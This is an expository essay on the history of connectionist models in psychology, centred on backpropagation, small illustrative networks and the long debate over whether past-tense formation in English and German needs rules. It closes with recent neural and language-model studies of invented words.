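By the late 1970s, psychologists had reasons to look at networks again. Rogers and McClelland (2014), in *Parallel Distributed Processing at 25*, recall that symbolic models were failing to capture how strongly context affects perception and language. McClelland helped found the movement, so this history is partisan, but its examples, some of which appear below, are good. McClelland, Rumelhart and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton began writing a book in December 1981. They expected to finish in six months,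 but it took four years and filled two volumes.

Rumelhart and McClelland (1986), in *Parallel Distributed Processing*, could answer Minsky and Papert because Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams had found a practical way to train hidden units. David Parker and Yann Le Cun had independently arrived at similar methods. The method, now called backpropagation, needs units that respond smoothly. A unit with a sharp threshold usually does the same thing after a tiny change in a weight, which gives no clue about whether the change was in the right direction. The usual replacement is the logistic function,

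a = 1/(1 + e^(−net))

which rises in an S-shaped curve from near 0 for large negative inputs, through 0.5 when the net input is 0, to near 1 for large positive ones. Its slope at any point is a(1 − a), so a unit is most sensitive to its input when its activity is 0.5.

Training then has two stages. First, activity runs forward from the inputs to the outputs, and each output unit gets an error signal, δ = (t − a)a(1 − a), which is its error multiplied by its sensitivity. Then the error signals run backwards. A hidden unit's error signal is its own sensitivity multiplied by the sum of the error signals of the units it feeds, each multiplied by the weight of the connection to that unit. Every weight then changes by Δwᵢⱼ = ηδᵢaⱼ.

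Suppose a hidden unit with an activity of 0.5 feeds two output units through weights of 2 and −1. The output units' error signals are 0.1 and 0.05, which means both should have been more active. Raising the hidden unit's activity would help the first and hurt the second, but the net effect would be positive, since 2 × 0.1 − 1 × 0.05 = 0.15. Multiplying this sum by the hidden unit's sensitivity of 0.25 gives it an error signal of about 0.04, so connections to it from active inputs become slightly stronger. The same calculation works for any number of layers.

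Rumelhart admitted that backpropagation, unlike Rosenblatt's rule, isn't guaranteed to find a solution when one exists, though in practice it found one in "virtually every case". He was more worried that it was slow. Moderately difficult problems took tens or hundreds of thousands of presentations, and he thought networks with more than a few hundred thousand connections were impractical. Faster computers have since removed that limit. His other worry, which still applies, was that many different sets of weights can fit the same examples but give different answers for new cases. Success in training therefore doesn't show that a network has learned what its teacher intended.

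### The rule of 78

A network small enough to check by hand can show how networks hold a regularity and an exception at once. Rumelhart and McClelland built one in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* to explain how their much larger verb model worked. It has eight input units and eight output units, with a connection from every input to every output. It has no hidden units, so a version of Rosenblatt's rule is enough to train it.

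Each input pattern turns on one unit from 1, 2 and 3, one from 4, 5 and 6, and one from 7 and 8, which makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 patterns. Under a regularity called the rule of 78, the output copies the first two units and swaps 7 and 8, so 247 becomes 248 and 358 becomes 357. The one exception is 147, which stays 147.

The output units respond with some randomness. Each comes on with probability

p = 1/(1 + e^(−(net − θ)/T))

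where T, the "temperature", controls how random the response is. In this example all the thresholds θ are 0 and T is 15. If three active inputs each have a weight of 15 to an output unit, its net input is 45. Then 45/15 is 3, and p is 1/(1 + e^(−3)), or about 0.95. With weights of −15, the net input is −45 and the unit comes on only about 5 per cent of the time. Even when every unit is 95 per cent reliable, all eight will be right together only about two times in three (0.95⁸), so the network needs larger weights to be consistent.

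Rumelhart and McClelland first trained the network on two patterns, the exception and one regular pattern (258 becomes 257), showing it each one 20 times. After that, each output unit was correct close to 90 per cent of the time. With only two patterns to learn, the network had no way to treat one as regular and the other as the exception.

They then trained it on all 18 patterns. After ten rounds it had learned the regularity but was getting the exception wrong, turning 147 into 148. It had handled this pattern better before this training. After 40 rounds it still made the mistake more than half the time, but by 500 rounds it was almost always right on all the patterns. In each round, 17 patterns push the weights towards swapping 7 and 8, and only one pushes the other way. But the learning rule changes weights only after mistakes, so once the network makes few mistakes on the regular patterns,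 most of the remaining corrections come from the exception.

The net input to output unit 7 shows how both can fit. Suppose the network has learned only the rule, with a weight of −50 from input 7, 50 from input 8 and 0 from the rest. To fit the exception as well, it could use −120 from input 7, 120 from input 8, 90 from inputs 1 and 4, and −30 from inputs 2, 3, 5 and 6. (These are round numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. The trained network's own weights were less tidy.)

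| Input pattern | Unit 7 should be | Net input, rule only | Net input, rule and exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 258 | On | 50 | −30 − 30 + 120 = 60 |
| 257 | Off | −50 | −30 − 30 − 120 = −180 |
| 157 | Off | −50 | 90 − 30 − 120 = −60 |
| 147 | On | −50 (wrong) | 90 + 90 − 120 = 60 |

Inputs 1 and 4 can overcome the regular pattern together, but neither can alone. Output unit 8 needs the same weights with the signs reversed.

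No unit in this network stands for the rule, and no separate part applies it. Rumelhart and McClelland compare this with a honeycomb, an image they credit to the psychologist Elizabeth Bates. Balls of wax pressed together form hexagons, so a rule describes the result, but the wax contains no statement of the rule. The comparison fits the network better at the end of training than earlier. When the network has learned only the regularity, "swap 7 and 8" can be read off four of its weights. By the end, the weights that produce the regular answers also produce the exception, so they can't be separated into some for the rule and others for the exception.

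This result depends heavily on the training schedule. The exception made up half of the first lessons and one-eighteenth of the later ones, and Rumelhart and McClelland say they arranged the training to work against it. The example shows that one learning process can produce early success, then a relapse, then recovery. Whether children relapse for the same reason depends on what they hear.

### Recall from partial cues

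People can often remember someone from a partial description, even one that is slightly wrong. A computer can look people up in an index of their features, but a mistake in the description then leads it to the wrong entry or to none.

In *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing*, McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton describe a network that stores facts about 27 members of two imaginary gangs, the Jets and the Sharks. Each person has a unit, and it and the units for that person's name, gang, age, education, marital status and occupation excite each other. Units for incompatible features, such as "single" and "married", inhibit each other, and so do the units for different people. Turning on "Shark" and "in his 20s" sends activity to every Shark and everyone in his twenties, but only Ken receives it from both. His unit suppresses the others and turns on his name and other features. A wrong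 cue weakens the response, but the network still finds the right person unless the cues now fit someone else better.

The network can also fill in missing facts. If Lance's occupation is left out, the units for the people most similar to him become partly active and activate the unit for "burglar", which is his actual occupation. If someone turns on only "Jet", the units for being single, in one's twenties and educated to junior high school become the most active in their groups. Each of these features is shared by nine of the fifteen Jets, though no Jet has all three. A programmer could write a procedure to compute these typical features, but the network produces them through the same process that retrieves a name. That process would also produce a wrong guess about an unusual Jet, just as people guess wrong when they rely on stereotypes.

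### Distributed representations and damage

The gang network has one unit for each person, so destroying Ken's unit would destroy the memory of Ken. In a distributed representation, each item is a pattern over many units, and each unit is part of many patterns. If 20 units each stand for one word, they can represent 20 words. The same units have over a million (2²⁰) possible on-off patterns, but a network can't use most of them because patterns that are too similar interfere with each other.

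Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski tested how damage affects such a network, in work published in Rumelhart and McClelland's first volume. They trained it to go from the letters of 20 short words to their meanings through a middle layer of 20 units. Each meaning was a random set of features. The network learned slowly, taking about 5,000 presentations of each word to reach 99.9 per cent accuracy. Removing any one middle unit caused a few more errors on several words instead of wiping out one word. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network made 140 errors, 83 of which were exactly the meaning of another word. Some people with brain damage make a similar mistake, reading "peach" aloud as "apricot".

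Hinton and Sejnowski then added random noise to the connections to and from the middle layer, which changed each weight by about half its size on average. This cut performance from 99.3 to 64.3 per cent. The network relearned the words much faster than it had first learned them. When they retrained it on only 18 of the words, it also improved on the two they had left out, from 30 to 90 correct answers out of 100. With a different pair left out, the score rose from 17 to 98. The meanings were random, so the 18 words contained no information about the other two. The network improved on those two because every weight helps to store many words, so undoing the damage for some partly undoes it for the rest.

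Researchers could look for this surprising result in patients. But it is fragile, since retraining on only 15 words made the network slightly worse at the other five. Hinton and Sejnowski had made no serious attempt to fit their simulation to data from particular patients, so the resemblance to brain damage was suggestive at most.

### Many soft constraints at once

Rogers and McClelland compare "The birdwatcher saw the bird with binoculars" with "The bird saw the birdwatcher with binoculars". In the first sentence, the binoculars are used for seeing, while in the second they usually belong to the birdwatcher. The grammar allows both readings of each sentence, and people choose between them using their knowledge that birds don't use binoculars. This knowledge is a soft constraint, because other evidence can outweigh it. In a children's story about a bird detective, for example, the second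 sentence might mean that the bird used the binoculars.

In a network, each unit can stand for a hypothesis and each weight for how well two hypotheses fit together. Rumelhart's example is the Necker cube, a line drawing of a cube that can be seen as facing either of two ways. His network has eight units for the corners of the cube in one interpretation and eight for the other. Each unit is excited by three neighbouring corners of the same cube and inhibited by two rivals in the other. Two rivals exactly cancel three neighbours, so we can set the weights to 1 and −1.5. When all five are on, the unit's net input is 3 − 3 = 0, and a small input from the drawing turns it on. When both rivals but only two neighbours are on, the net input is 2 − 3 = −1, and the unit turns off. The network has 65,536 (2¹⁶) possible states, but it almost always ends with one complete cube on and the other off.

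The physicist John Hopfield had shown in 1982 why networks like this settle. A state's score is the sum of wᵢⱼaᵢaⱼ over every pair of units, plus each active unit's input from outside. If connections are equally strong in both directions and units change one at a time, no change lowers the score. The network therefore settles in a state whose score no single change would raise. This may not be the best state, since reaching a better one might require several units to change together. Rumelhart's network also stays in the state where it settles, whereas people who keep looking at a Necker cube see it flip.

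McClelland and Rumelhart's model of reading had more evidence behind it. People identify a letter more accurately in a word than on its own, which is hard to explain if they must identify the letters before they consider the word. In the model, units for letters and units for words excite each other. Suppose a reader sees W, O, R and a blotted letter that could be R or K. Only the unit for WORK gets support from all four positions, so it becomes the most active word unit and sends activity back to the unit for K.

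The model also reproduces the finding that readers perceive letters better in made-up words with regular spelling, such as SLET, than in random strings. Psychologists had explained this by saying that readers use spelling rules, but the model has none. SLET resembles several real words, and the units for those words support its letters. SLNT breaks the spelling rules but also resembles several real words, and both the model and human readers recognized its letters just as well. This result is better evidence than a general resemblance to the brain, because an explanation based on spelling rules gives no reason to expect it. It isn't evidence about learning, since McClelland and Rumelhart set the model's weights by hand.

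### The hundred-step argument

A nerve cell takes several thousandths of a second to respond, roughly a million times longer than a computer component of the 1980s. At five thousandths of a second per step, a brain working one step at a time could take only about a hundred steps in the half second it needs to recognize a word. The computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard used this estimate in 1982 to argue that the brain must do most of its work in parallel. McClelland and colleagues add that a serial program takes longer with every extra constraint it must check, whereas people get faster when they have more clues.

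Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that this argument concerns only the hardware, since a brain could carry out many symbolic operations at once. For example, a production system that compares all its rules with memory simultaneously and applies one every twentieth of a second could apply ten rules in half a second, with ten neural steps for each. So the argument rules out running an ordinary serial program on nerve cells, but not the symbolic approach.

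Rumelhart and McClelland's book answers part of this well. John Anderson's ACT*, a symbolic theory, assumed that people can match many rules at once but did not specify the drawbacks of doing so. In a network, patterns processed at the same time interfere with one another, and people also mix up patterns when they have to handle several together. A theorist who treats parallel processing as a hardware detail has no principled way to predict which mix-ups will occur.

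They also rejected the comparison with software. A program in a high-level language such as Pascal corresponds exactly to its machine instructions, but only because a compiler produced them from the program. If someone had written the instructions directly, they might not match any Pascal program. Nobody compiled the brain from a higher-level description, so symbolic rules may describe its behaviour only approximately. Rumelhart and McClelland compared symbolic theories to Newton's mechanics, which works well for ordinary objects but fails in cases where quantum theory still holds. In Marr's terms, they claimed that networks describe the algorithm and not just the implementation.

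Something that belongs only to the implementation can still matter to psychology. If it determines which words a patient confuses or how well a reader sees the letters in SLNT, psychologists have to include it to predict these things. The Newtonian comparison is an analogy, though, and supporting it would require cases where symbolic theories fail and networks succeed. The reading model provided one such case, but it did not show that the same holds for reasoning.

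### How far the units resemble neurons

A nerve cell, like a unit, combines exciting and inhibiting signals from many others, and learning probably changes the strength of its connections. Rumelhart and McClelland cite estimates of 10 to 100 billion neurons in the brain, with 1,000 to 100,000 connections each. If every neuron in the cortex reached 1,000 others, and each of those reached 1,000 different ones, any neuron could reach any other in at most four steps. This suggests that the brain can combine a lot of information in few steps. But the calculation is optimistic because, as they also say, most connections are short, so neighbouring neurons will often reach the same cells.

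The network researchers called their models "neurally inspired" and did not present them as models of actual neurons. They mostly ignored the brain's particular circuits and the location of its cells. Some units in the models stand for a whole word or a hypothesis, and nobody claimed to have found a single cell that does this.

Backpropagation is harder to reconcile with biology. Error signals have to travel backwards through the network, each scaled by the weight of the forward connection, but nerve cells normally send impulses in one direction. Rumelhart and McClelland acknowledged the need for a return path and noted that brain regions usually have connections both ways. Those connections could carry the error signals, but their strengths would not necessarily match those of the forward connections. The method also needs a target value for every output unit, which a learner seldom has.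 These are serious objections to backpropagation as an account of how brains learn. They count less against the trained network, since a different process might produce similar weights.

McClelland and colleagues said they liked these models mainly for psychological and computational reasons, and that the likeness to the brain was a bonus. They also wanted to keep part of the computer metaphor. They wrote that over seconds and minutes, thinking does move from one state to the next, as people try an idea, drop it and take up another. McClelland (1988), in *Connectionist Models and Psychological Evidence*, says that researchers in the field generally accepted the computer as a useful approximate description of thought on this longer timescale. Networks were meant to explain what happens within each step.

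McClelland also concedes that someone could build a conventional computer out of connectionist units. The claim that the mind is a network therefore rules out very little by itself. Researchers can instead test a particular model, with its connections, its way of learning and its training examples.

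## Whether rule-like behaviour needs rules: the English past tense

In 1986, Rumelhart and McClelland published the connectionist model that critics would examine more closely than any other. It turns the present tense of an English verb into the past tense, "walk" into "walked" and "go" into "went". Adding "-ed" looks like following a rule, but they had put no rules into the model. If it behaved as English speakers do, rule-like behaviour would no longer be good evidence that people have rules in their heads.

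### Why "walked" and "went" became the test case

Seidenberg and Plaut (2014), in *Quasiregularity and Its Discontents*, give three reasons why the past tense made a good test, despite being such a small piece of grammar. Most English verbs form it the same way. People readily extend the pattern to verbs they have never heard, so the past tense of the invented verb "wug" is "wugged". About 180 verbs depart from the pattern, though seldom at random. "Kept", "slept" and "wept" form a family, and "made" has most of the sounds of "make".

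Before 1986 these facts seemed to require two mechanisms, a rule and a memory for exceptions. Speakers could not remember "wugged" without having heard it, and no sensible rule turns "go" into "went".

The way children learn the past tense seemed to confirm this. At first they use only a few past tenses, mostly of common irregular verbs, and correctly say "came", "got" and "went". Later they use many more verbs, most of them regular, and begin to say "comed" or "goed", even if they used to say "came" and "went". Psychologists call this overregularization. At this stage children can also add "-ed" to invented verbs. In 1958 Jean Berko taught children that "rick" was the name of an action, and they tended to say that someone "ricked" yesterday. Finally children return to the correct irregular forms but still add "-ed" to new verbs.

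Children say "goed" even though adults don't, so they can't be copying it. The obvious explanation is that they memorize a few words, discover the rule, apply it too widely and then learn the exceptions. Rumelhart and McClelland point out that these stages aren't sharply separated. A child may use the correct form, a form like "goed" and a form like "wented" in one conversation, and the last transition takes years. They thought a network that changed gradually might explain this better than the discovery of a rule.

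### How the model coded a verb

The input to a network of this kind is an unordered set of units, each on or off. "Pit" and "tip" contain the same three sounds, so a network with one unit for each sound could not distinguish them. Rumelhart and McClelland borrowed a solution from the psychologist Wayne Wickelgren, who had proposed breaking words into overlapping triples of sounds. "Cat" becomes #ca, cat and at#, where # marks the edge of the word.

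With 35 distinct sounds, there are 42,875 possible triples (35³), not counting those at the edges of words. Connecting every input triple to every output triple would take about two billion weights. Triples of whole sounds are also too specific, because what a network learned about verbs ending in "-ack" would not carry over to verbs ending in "-ap", although both take the same past-tense ending.

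Rumelhart and McClelland therefore described each sound by features, such as whether it is a vowel, where in the mouth a speaker makes it and whether the vocal cords vibrate. Each unit stands for a triple of features. One unit comes on for any vowel between two consonants that block the flow of air through the mouth, so it is on for "came", "pat" and "dig". Many of the 1,210 possible triples are redundant, and the model uses 460. Each run of three sounds turns on 16 units, so "came" turns on at most 48. Rumelhart and McClelland also turned on most of the units that nearly matched, so that the network would treat similar words alike.

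The network has 460 input units for the present tense, 460 output units for the past, and no hidden units. Its 211,600 weights connect every input to every output. It learns the same way as the small rule-of-78 network, with the correct past tense as its target.

"Walk", "look" and "help" end in a voiceless sound, made without vibrating the vocal cords, and add a "t" sound in the past tense. Whenever the network leaves out that "t", training increases the weights between the units for a voiceless ending and the units for a final "t". Those weights affect every verb with a voiceless ending, including verbs the network has never been given.

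The active output units almost never match a word exactly, so Rumelhart and McClelland had candidate words compete to account for them. Each candidate received a strength between 0 and 1. For "give", the candidates were "gave", "give", "gived" and "gaved".

### Ten verbs, then 420

Rumelhart and McClelland chose 506 verbs and ranked them by how often their "-ing" forms appear in written English. They first trained the network for 10 cycles on the top ten, all irregular except "look" and "live". Then they added 410 less frequent verbs, 334 of them regular, and trained it on all 420 for another 190 cycles. They kept the remaining 86 verbs for testing.

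After the first 10 cycles the network did well on its ten verbs. When the other 410 were added, it got worse at the frequent irregular ones. Until about cycle 30, forms like "gived" and "gaved" were together stronger than the correct form. The correct forms then recovered, and by the end the network made almost no errors on the 420 verbs. The temporary errors had the same cause as in the rule-of-78 network, as hundreds of regular verbs outweighed the exceptions.

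The model also reproduced some details of children's speech that Rumelhart and McClelland had not designed it to. Preschool children often leave a verb unchanged if it already ends in "t" or "d", as adults correctly do with "hit", and the network had the same tendency. Children overregularize verbs like "blow" and "know" most often, and verbs like "feel" and "catch" least often. The network ranked the classes of irregular verb in a similar order, especially just after training on the 410 verbs began.

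The linguist Joan Bybee and the psychologist Dan Slobin had suggested that children find "blew" hard because it sounds so different from "blow" that they don't realize the two belong together. This can't be why it was hard for the network, which always received the two forms as a pair. Most English past tenses keep all the sounds of the verb and end in "t" or "d". "Blew" does neither, whereas "felt" ends in "t". The model therefore gave psychologists another possible explanation of the children's errors, which is that "blew" is hard because it departs further from the usual pattern.

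### The test on new verbs

A stored list of the 420 verbs and their past tenses would also get them all right, so the 86 new verbs were a more important test. The network produced over 90 per cent of their features correctly, and almost 85 per cent for the irregular verbs. These figures overstate the network's success, because guessing would get 50 per cent of the features right and a few wrong features can turn one word into another.

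Rumelhart and McClelland therefore also had the network select from a very large set of possible sound sequences, and counted any word with a strength of at least 0.2 as a response. This method was so slow that using it throughout training would have taken over three years of computer time. The network gave regular endings to most of the 14 new irregular verbs, producing "catched" and "digged", as someone who had never heard "caught" or "dug" might do. It also produced "wept" and "clung", alongside "weeped" and "clinged", so it had learned something about the irregular families.

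Its results on the 72 new regular verbs were disputed. Pinker and Prince counted the results again in their 1988 critique, *On Language and Connectionism*.

| Responses with a strength of at least 0.2 | Example | Number of verbs |
|---|---|---|
| Only the correct form | | 48 |
| The correct form and at least one other | "mailed" and "membled" for "mail" | 12 |
| Only wrong forms | "typted" for "type" | 6 |
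| None | "jump", "soak" | 6 |

Rumelhart and McClelland reported that the network's responses included the correct form for 60 of the 66 verbs it responded to, or 91 per cent. Pinker and Prince counted every verb with a wrong or missing response as a failure, giving 24 failures among 72 verbs, or a third. The two counts differ mainly because the network produced both a right and a wrong answer for twelve verbs.

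Rumelhart and McClelland conceded that people probably wouldn't say "membled" or "toureder" (for "toured"), and suggested that extra connections among the output units might filter out such forms. They also pointed out that the young children in Berko's experiment gave the regular past tense for only 51 per cent of the invented verbs. Pinker and Prince replied that such experiments underestimate what children know, and that children grow into adults, who can always produce the past tense of "soak". By the time it made these errors, the network had gone through its regular verbs at least 190 times. Pinker and Prince are right that it isn't a model of an adult speaker, but the scores alone don't show whether the fault lay in networks in general or in this particular design.

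### Pinker and Prince's objections to the design

The psychologist Steven Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince admired the model's precision and called it a "tour de force". They argued that most of its failures came from its basic design, and that a network could avoid them only by copying the theory it was meant to replace.

The model gives some different words the same code. In Oykangand, an Australian language, "albal" means "straight" and "albalbal" means "ramrod straight". "Albal" breaks into #al, alb, lba, bal and al#. "Albalbal" breaks into the same five triples, with some repeated, but a unit can only be on or off, so the repeats don't change the code. A theory of how people represent words has to apply to Oykangand speakers too, though Rumelhart and McClelland had claimed only that their code was sufficient for 500 common English verbs, which is true.

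The network can also learn rules that no human language has, such as forming the past tense by reversing the verb, so that "pit" becomes "tip". To learn to reverse verbs, it needs a strong weight from each triple ABC to the triple CBA. To learn to leave them unchanged, it needs one from ABC to ABC, which is no easier. The model therefore can't explain why languages often keep the verb intact and never reverse it. A conventional program can reverse a word just as easily, though, which weakens this objection. Linguists who use rules also have to add limits on which rules people can learn, although they had already worked on those limits for decades.

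The objection about the sounds of the ending is better. "Walked" ends in a "t" sound, "jogged" in "d", and "patted" in a vowel followed by "d". The plurals "cats", "dogs" and "horses" vary in the same way, with "s", "z" and a vowel followed by "z". So do possessives such as "Pat's" and "George's", and adjectives such as "hooked" and "one-handed". Pinker and Prince explain all of these with two basic endings, "d" and "z", and two general facts about English pronunciation. Speakers put a vowel before the ending if its consonant would otherwise be too similar to the one before it. If not, they make the ending voiceless after a voiceless consonant, so "walk" plus "d" comes out as "walkt". Rumelhart and McClelland's network learned only the past tense, so separate networks for plurals and possessives would each have to learn the pattern again. A single network for all the endings might apply what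 it learned from one to the others, but nobody had built one.

Finally, the model's only input is the sound of a verb, so it can't give different past tenses to verbs that sound alike. "Ring" and "wring" sound alike, but their past tenses are "rang" and "wrung", and an army that surrounds a city has "ringed" it. In baseball, a batter who hits a high ball that a fielder catches has "flied out". Pinker and Prince explain the last two cases by arguing that irregular past tenses belong to the roots of verbs. These two verbs come from the nouns "ring" and "fly ball". Nouns have no past tense to pass on, so the verbs take the regular ending.

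### The mixture of verbs that children learn

Rumelhart and McClelland thought the dip in performance was their best evidence, but Pinker and Prince argued that the choice of training examples had caused it. Regular verbs made up 2 of the first 10 verbs in training (20 per cent) and 336 of the later set of 420 (80 per cent). A sudden increase in irregular verbs could have had the opposite effect.

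Rumelhart and McClelland had anticipated part of this. They assumed that children can learn the past tense only of verbs whose present tense they already know well, so rapid vocabulary growth would bring in many regular verbs at once, without parents suddenly starting to use them. They admitted that their model's training exaggerated the change.

To check this, Pinker and Prince counted the verbs in the psychologist Roger Brown's records of three children, Adam, Eve and Sarah, at five stages of development. About half of each child's verbs were regular at every stage, with no consistent rise before the errors began. In the network's second phase, each of the 420 verbs appeared once in every cycle, so regular verbs came up four times as often as irregular ones. In 49 hours of speech that Eve heard while she was making these errors, adults used irregular verbs three times as often as regular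 ones.

Plurals are another problem for the explanation. Most of the common English nouns are regular, so children never go through a period when most of their plurals are irregular. Yet Adam said "feet" nine times, starting at two years and four months, before he first said "foots" at three years and nine months.

Pinker and Prince suggested that when children first say "went", they have not yet recognized it as the past tense of "go". Children can't learn how past tenses relate to present tenses until they have matched some pairs. This fits the finding that younger children often use the present tense where they need the past, and rarely do so once they begin to overregularize. Rumelhart and McClelland gave their model the pairs from the beginning, so it left out this part of the learning.

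How often children make these errors also matters. In 1992 Gary Marcus and colleagues, including Pinker, analysed the speech of 83 children and found that the typical child overregularized only about 2.5 per cent of irregular past tenses. In the model, by contrast, the wrong forms were stronger than the right ones for about 20 cycles. The children's rate varied a good deal, though. A boy called Abe made the error far more often than most, and even Adam and Sarah went through periods when it was common.

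The objection about training does not show that the dip requires a rule. Pinker and Prince themselves sketched a program in which many possible rules compete, and it can produce a dip in much the same way as the network. Each rule gains one point of strength for every verb that fits it. To choose a past tense, the program scores each rule by multiplying its strength by the proportion of the verb's features that it matches. Suppose the program has learned "spoke" from one example, and this narrow rule matches three quarters of the features of "speak". "Spoke" then scores 0.75 × 1 = 0.75. The broad rule for adding "-ed" matches only a fifth of the features but has two examples, so "speaked" scores 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. After two more regular verbs, "speaked" scores 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, and the program starts to make the mistake. The dip comes from competition and gradual strengthening, which either kind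 of theory can include, so children's errors are much weaker evidence for either side than people had supposed.

### The words-and-rules theory

Pinker went on to develop a theory in which speakers store irregular past tenses in memory as words, and form regular ones by adding an ending to the stem, whatever it sounds like. Remembering an irregular form blocks the rule, so a child who fails to retrieve "went" in time adds the regular ending and says "goed".

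The theory explains a good deal about irregular verbs. The ten most common verbs in English, counting all their forms, are irregular, as we should expect if people forget irregular forms that they seldom hear. Many less common irregular verbs belong to families such as "blow", "grow" and "throw", and people remember lists better when the items are similar. But some verbs that sound like these, such as "flow" and "glow", are regular. People can apply the regular pattern to every kind of verb without such help from memory.

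Sandeep Prasada and Pinker tested this in 1993 with invented verbs. "Plip" resembles "slip" and "plop", while "ploamph" resembles nothing in English, yet people form "ploamphed" as easily as "plipped". A network like Rumelhart and McClelland's should do worse on "ploamph", because it learned from words with other sounds. Prasada and Pinker also found that people produce irregular past tenses more easily if the verbs are common, but frequency makes little or no difference for regular ones. We should expect this if only irregular forms come from memory.

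In 2002 the two sides debated the evidence in the same journal. Pinker and Ullman (2002), in *The past and future of the past tense*, connected the theory to two memory systems in the brain. They argued that irregular forms depend on declarative memory, which stores facts and words, and that the rule depends on the procedural system, which also supports skills. They added that there is no special module for exceptions. Words and rules can both express the past tense, and Pinker and Ullman held that a new irregular form arises when learners memorize a complex word whole.

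McClelland and Patterson (2002), in *Rules or connections in past-tense inflections*, drew three predictions from the theory. Children should acquire the regular ending suddenly, the ending should apply uniformly whatever a verb means or sounds like, and brain damage should be able to disrupt the rule separately from memory. A connectionist account predicts the opposite in each case.

Seidenberg and Plaut review experiments on the second prediction. The middle column of the table shows the expected result if only irregular forms are sensitive to sound and meaning.

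| Case | Result if the division were strict | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| "Gling", an invented verb that resembles "sing" and "ring" | "Glinged" | 75 per cent of adults' responses were "glang" or "glung" |
| "Sprink", introduced in a story about eating and drinking | "Sprinked", as in other stories | They preferred "sprank", but chose "sprinked" after a story about eye problems |
| A batter who "flied out" or "flew out" | "Flied" good, "flew" bad | They rated "flied" 4.3 and "flew" 3.9 out of 7 |
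| An animal that eats rats or mice | "Rats-eater" bad, "mice-eater" as good as "mouse-eater" | "Mice-eater" fell between the two |

The last case concerns plurals in compounds. On Pinker's account, people can put a stored word such as "mice" inside a compound, but they add the regular plural ending only after forming the compound. This explains why "rats-eater" sounds wrong. However, "sports reporter" and "weapons inspector" also contain regular plurals, and they sound fine.

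In the theory's defence, Pinker proposed that the similarity of "gling" to real irregular verbs sometimes interferes with the rule, and Huang and Pinker criticized the procedure of the "sprink" experiment, which used very few verbs. Both replies are reasonable, but the additional factors that defenders bring in are nearly always sound and meaning, which a connectionist would have expected to matter. Seidenberg and Plaut also find that, across the studies, almost everything that affects irregular verbs affects regular ones too, to a lesser degree. This counts against a strict division between the two, though there could still be a rule that other processes sometimes override.

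A few patients with brain damage have trouble with only regular or only irregular verbs, but most have trouble with both and more with one. McClelland and Patterson explained this difference without a separate rule. They argued that irregular verbs rely more on meaning, so patients who are losing their knowledge of word meanings do worse on them. Regular past tenses often end in awkward consonant clusters, such as the one in "flaked", so patients who have difficulty with speech sounds do worse on those. These patients also have difficulty with "strict", which ends in the same cluster but isn't a past tense. This is good evidence for at least part of the explanation, because damage to a past-tense rule would not affect "strict".

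### Later networks

Pinker and Prince thought the faults of the 1986 model were mostly built into networks, but later researchers found that several were not. In the early 1990s, Kim Plunkett and Virginia Marchman built networks that began making mistakes on individual verbs they had previously got right, without a sudden change in the training set. In *Rules or Connections?* (1992), Daugherty and Seidenberg described a network that generalized well to new verbs and reproduced the effects of frequency that Pinker had taken as evidence for a rule. A network can produce these effects because a rare regular verb benefits from everything the network has learned about other regular verbs, while a rare irregular verb depends mainly on its own few appearances.

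Marc Joanisse and Seidenberg added meaning to the input in 1999, so their network could give "ring" and "wring" different past tenses. Pinker and Ullman objected that the network had one unit for each word's meaning. They argued that these units served as entries in a mental dictionary, which made the network a version of their own theory. In 2009, Anna Woollams and colleagues got the same results with each word's meaning spread over many units, which answers that objection.

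These models are now outdated, as are the networks that reopened the argument in 2018. That year Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell used a design from machine translation, which reads a verb one sound at a time and then produces the past tense in the same way. It doesn't use triples, so it can distinguish "albal" from "albalbal". They trained it on most of a list of about 4,000 English verbs, and it gave the correct past tense for nearly 99 per cent of the regular verbs that were not in its training data. They also reported that it ranked possible past tenses for invented verbs similarly to people. By then it was no longer reasonable to claim that a network would inevitably produce forms like "membled".

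It was less certain whether the network treated new verbs as people do. In 2019 Maria Corkery, Yevgen Matusevych and Sharon Goldwater trained Kirov and Cotterell's network repeatedly from different random starting weights, and its agreement with people varied widely between runs. Even when they pooled the runs, treating each as a participant in an experiment, the results matched people's responses less closely than those of a program Adam Albright and Bruce Hayes had published in 2003.

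Albright and Hayes's program belongs to neither side. It learns many rules, each for a particular set of sounds and with its own degree of reliability. The program led them to look for patterns among regular verbs that the words-and-rules theory gave no reason to expect. For example, every English verb that ends in a voiceless hissing sound, such as "rush" or "miss", is regular. People rate the regular past tense of an invented verb more highly when the verb belongs to a reliable group like this. This is evidence against a single rule that ignores the sound of the verb, but not against rules in general.

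### German plurals

In the English past tense, the regular pattern is also the most common, so it is hard to tell whether people extend it because it is a rule or because it is common. German plurals seemed to offer a way to tell. The ending "-s" is among the rarest of several plural endings, yet speakers use it for names and many borrowed words. In 1995 Marcus and colleagues argued that "-s" is nonetheless the regular ending. If so, a network that extends the most frequent pattern should give these words the wrong plural.

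Seidenberg and Plaut report that other researchers disputed this description. Those researchers argued that the choice of a German plural depends on both sound and meaning, and that speakers often give new nouns an ending other than "-s". The dispute was therefore partly about how German plurals work, as well as about networks.

In 2020, Kate McCurdy, Goldwater and Adam Lopez asked German speakers for the plurals of invented nouns. The speakers often disagreed. They used two endings, "-s" and "-en", more often on nouns that didn't sound typically German, which is roughly how a default should behave. A network like Kirov and Cotterell's learned to extend the ending that speakers used most, but its answers varied less than theirs, and it did not reserve "-s" and "-en" for unusual nouns. Marcus's prediction was therefore partly right about the networks of that time, although German speakers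 do not follow a single default either.

### Language models and invented words

Large language models learn from far more text than any of these networks did, and they easily form the past tense of ordinary English verbs. Correct answers therefore no longer distinguish the theories, so researchers now study how a model produces them. In 2025, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues did this by giving GPT-J, an open model from 2021, invented adjectives to turn into nouns, which requires a choice between "-ness" and "-ity".

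They compared GPT-J's choices with those of two simpler programs that had learned from the same text, one using rules and the other using analogy with stored words. Both programs predicted GPT-J's answers equally well for types of adjective that nearly always take the same noun ending, as in "selfishness" and "availability". The analogy program did much better for adjectives in "-ive" and "-ous", where the noun ending varies. GPT-J was also sensitive to how often individual words appeared, even in the regular cases.

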